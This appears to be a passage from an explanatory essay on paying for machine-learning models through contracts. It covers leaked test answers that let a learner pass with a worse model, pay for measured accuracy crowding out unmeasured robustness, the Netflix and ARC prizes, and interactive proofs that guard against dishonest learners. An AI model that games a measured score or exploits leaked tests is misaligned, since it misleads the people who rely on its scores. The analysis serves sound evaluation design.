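Even a partial leak weakens a contract. Under the hospital's offer of $250 for at least 90 correct answers out of 100, an honest learner uses about 350 examples and reaches an accuracy of 0.92. If the learner already has the answers to half the test cases, it needs to get only 40 of the other 50 right. It then does best with about 145 examples, which give an accuracy of 0.88. It passes 97% of the time instead of 84%, and its expected profit rises from $140 to $213. On average, the hospital pays more for a worse model, and it can't tell this from the test score.

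The same leak also weakens the incentive under linear pay. At $6.18 per percentage point, it halves the reward for real accuracy, so the learner collects about 125 examples instead of 176, while the payment rises from $552 to $578.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' other source of test data is cases gathered after the model goes into use. These avoid the mismatch with future patients, and they avoid the leak because the learner cannot have seen patients who have not yet arrived. The hospital can commit in advance to a rule, such as testing on the next 1,000 admissions, so that it cannot pick hard cases to save money. But the learner has to wait for payment, and in the meantime the hospital has to use an untested model or run it alongside its doctors.

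### When pay for accuracy crowds out robustness

A hospital also wants qualities that its test does not measure, such as robustness, which means that the model keeps working after a change like a new scanner. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides effort between several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. Its main example is teachers' pay. Bonuses for test results may lead teachers to put more effort into teaching basic skills and less into encouraging curiosity and clear writing.

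Suppose the learner spends x weeks on accuracy and y weeks on robustness. Each week on accuracy raises the score by one point, which is worth $6,000 to the hospital, and the test measures this exactly. The learner's cost, in thousands of dollars, is

½x² + ½y² + ½xy − 6(x + y)

The last term is the satisfaction that the learner takes in good work. Because of the xy term, each week on one task makes work on the other more of a burden. For a fixed fee, the learner does four weeks of each. If the hospital pays r thousand dollars per point of accuracy, the learner does best with

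x = 4 + 4r/3 and y = 4 − 2r/3

The table shows the joint gain in thousands of dollars. This gain is the value of the work to the hospital minus its cost to the learner, and a fixed fee can divide it between them in any way.

| Pay per point | Weeks on accuracy | Weeks on robustness | Joint gain if a week on robustness is worth $0 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 72 | 96 |
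| $3,000 | 8 | 2 | 66 | 78 | 90 |
| $6,000 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

If robustness has no value, the hospital should pay the full value of accuracy. If a week on robustness is worth as much as a week on accuracy, it should pay half that value. If a week on robustness is worth twice as much, the best contract is a fixed fee, even though the test is perfect and the learner responds strongly to money. A pass mark would not help, because any payment that gets the learner to spend eight weeks on accuracy leaves it willing to spend only two on robustness.

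Holmstrom and Milgrom give the best rate in general as

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast the cost of each task rises, and C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measurement is σ². In the example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half and there is no noise, so the rate is the value of accuracy minus half the value of robustness. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, as cleaning the data might. The hospital should then pay more for accuracy than accuracy alone is worth.

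The formula assumes that the principal can charge the agent up front. The case for weak incentives is stronger under limited liability. In the example, if the hospital cannot charge the learner anything, the rate that is best for the hospital is zero once robustness is worth as much as accuracy.

In the extreme case, the agent does not care how it divides its hours between tasks, and the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the agent to spend all its hours on that task, so a fixed wage is best even if the agent is risk-neutral. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and homeowners hate them. A builder who hurried would neglect the details that the homeowner cannot specify.

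This seems to contradict the basic model, in which a learner paid a flat fee makes no effort. The difference is that the learner in the 2023 models dislikes every hour of work, so it never works on robustness and pay for accuracy has nothing to crowd out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument matters for a learner with some professional pride or a reputation to protect, and only to the extent that this motivates it to work unprompted.

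In the example, if the hospital could also test robustness and paid $6,000 for a week's worth of either quality, the learner would spend eight weeks on both, and the joint gain would rise from $78,000 to $96,000. The extra test would therefore be worth up to $18,000 to the two sides together. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another. A hospital could pay one firm according to its test score and pay another a fixed fee to look for weaknesses.

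### Netflix's million dollars

Prize contests publish their payment rules, so they offer evidence of what happens when an organiser pays for a score. In October 2006, Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its system for predicting how many stars a customer would give a film. It measured error as the square root of the average squared error, and the target was to cut this from 0.9525 to 0.8572 stars. It also offered annual progress prizes of $50,000.

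Netflix released about 100 million ratings for training and withheld about 2.8 million. Teams submitted predictions for all the withheld ratings. Netflix used half of those ratings for the public leaderboard and the other half to decide the prize, and teams did not know which ratings were in which half.

In 2009, two teams finished with the same error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry about 20 minutes before The Ensemble. Their improvements on the public half had been 10.09% and 10.10%, respectively. The public scores were thus hardly inflated after almost three years and tens of thousands of submissions, which fits the later studies of test reuse. The public half was also large, with about 1.4 million ratings.

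Netflix never used the full winning system. Its engineers wrote in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. They had already adopted two methods from the 2007 progress prize, and by then the business was moving from DVDs to streaming, where viewing habits give additional, quicker evidence of a customer's taste. Simplicity also mattered to Netflix, but the contest rewarded only accuracy, and the winners blended hundreds of models to achieve it.

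### The ARC Prize

The organisers of the ARC Prize pay for more than the score. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists these prizes:

- $275,000 in eight prizes by rank, from $75,000 down to $15,000
- $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six equally weighted criteria
- $150,000 for a score of at least 85% on the private tasks

Entries run on the contest's own system, without internet access and within computing limits, so nobody can win with a system that is too expensive to run. Teams must also publish their code before they receive official private scores. A separate paper prize has six criteria, including accuracy, novelty and how well the method carries over to similar problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect an organiser to use rules this way because they regard constraints as a substitute for incentives where performance is hard to measure.

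The ARC Prize drew 1,455 teams in 2025, and the best scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative won with 91.25%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the number of teams as 3,543.

The prize terms were less firm than those of a contract in the basic model. The 2025 rules offered $700,000 to up to five teams that reached 85%, and an unclaimed grand prize was to continue the next year. In 2026, the same score earned a share of $150,000, and the grand prize went to the best written account. The 2026 rules promised the $150,000 to the first eligible solution, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. The organisers reserve the right to award prizes at their discretion. A team that must spend money before it knows the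 outcome can rely less on such an offer than on a signed contract.

ARC Prize's newer track, the *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, offers $700,000 for a score of 100%. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the track opened in March 2026. By the deadline in November, the best entry had reached 72.56%, so the prize remains unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% did not count because the contest excludes models that need an internet connection. A single learner would give up if the pass mark were this far out of reach, but the organisers kept teams working by guaranteeing $150,000 in prizes for the best scores at two earlier dates and at the deadline.

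### One winner among thousands

In a contract with one learner, it is hard to reward effort without knowing what accuracy is attainable. Prizes by rank solve this problem because if a task turns out to be harder than expected, every team scores lower, but one still comes first. The organiser also gets the best of many attempts, which is valuable when nobody knows which approach will work.

Entrants bear the cost of the contest. A learner will decline a contract that doesn't cover at least its expected costs, but the $700,000 ARC-AGI-2 prize comes to about $200 for each of the 3,543 teams, too little to pay for months of work. Most entrants must have had other reasons to take part, such as learning or recognition, and much of their work duplicates that of other teams. A hospital with an obscure triage problem could not count on thousands of volunteers.

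Luck also matters more with many entrants. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of getting 97 or more out of 100 test examples right. If 100 such models took the test and their errors were independent, at least one would reach 97 more than half the time. A pass mark that is high enough for one learner can therefore be far too low for many. Models for the same benchmark often make similar predictions, as Fregonara and colleagues note, so luck would raise the best score among 100 real entries by less than this calculation suggests.

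### Proof in place of payment

A client could also ask the learner to prove that its model is nearly as good as possible. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced this idea in 2021 under the name *PAC verification*. The client fixes a class of models, an acceptable shortfall ε and a small error probability δ. It then exchanges messages with the learner and decides whether to accept the model. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

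- If the learner is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the client accepts a model whose error is within ε of the best in the class.
- Whatever a dishonest learner does, the client accepts a worse model with probability at most δ.

A hospital cannot tell from a test score of 0.85 whether 0.95 was possible. It can learn this from a proof, at least for the chosen class of models. Saig and colleagues point out that a proof also holds against a learner who would do anything to deceive the hospital, whereas a contract relies on the learner pursuing its own profit.

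*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains that the client should need fewer labelled examples to check a model than to learn it alone. Goldwasser and colleagues found one class of models for which checking takes far fewer examples than learning, and another for which it takes nearly as many. For a third class, the learner has to choose which cases to have labelled, while the client can check the model with random ones. All three classes are simple mathematical families, much simpler than a modern neural network.

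*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a method that works for a general class:

1. The client draws a number of labelled examples of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the complexity of the class, and sends them to the learner.
2. The learner returns a model that it says is within ε/2 of the best possible on these examples.
3. The learner proves this claim through a protocol that takes the client much less computation than finding the best model would.
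4. The client accepts the model if the proof succeeds.

The first step needs about as many examples as the client would need to learn the model on its own. The method therefore suits a client with plenty of data but too little computing power. The hospital, however, is short of labelled data, which is the main thing it wants to buy.

A proof also does not give the learner a reason to do the work, so the hospital still has to pay, but it could pay very little above cost. If δ is 5%, an honest learner passes at least 95% of the time and one with an inadequate model at most 5%. By the two-level formula, the hospital then needs to offer only 1.11 times the cost of the work, including the proof, compared with 2.78 times the cost on the ten-item test.
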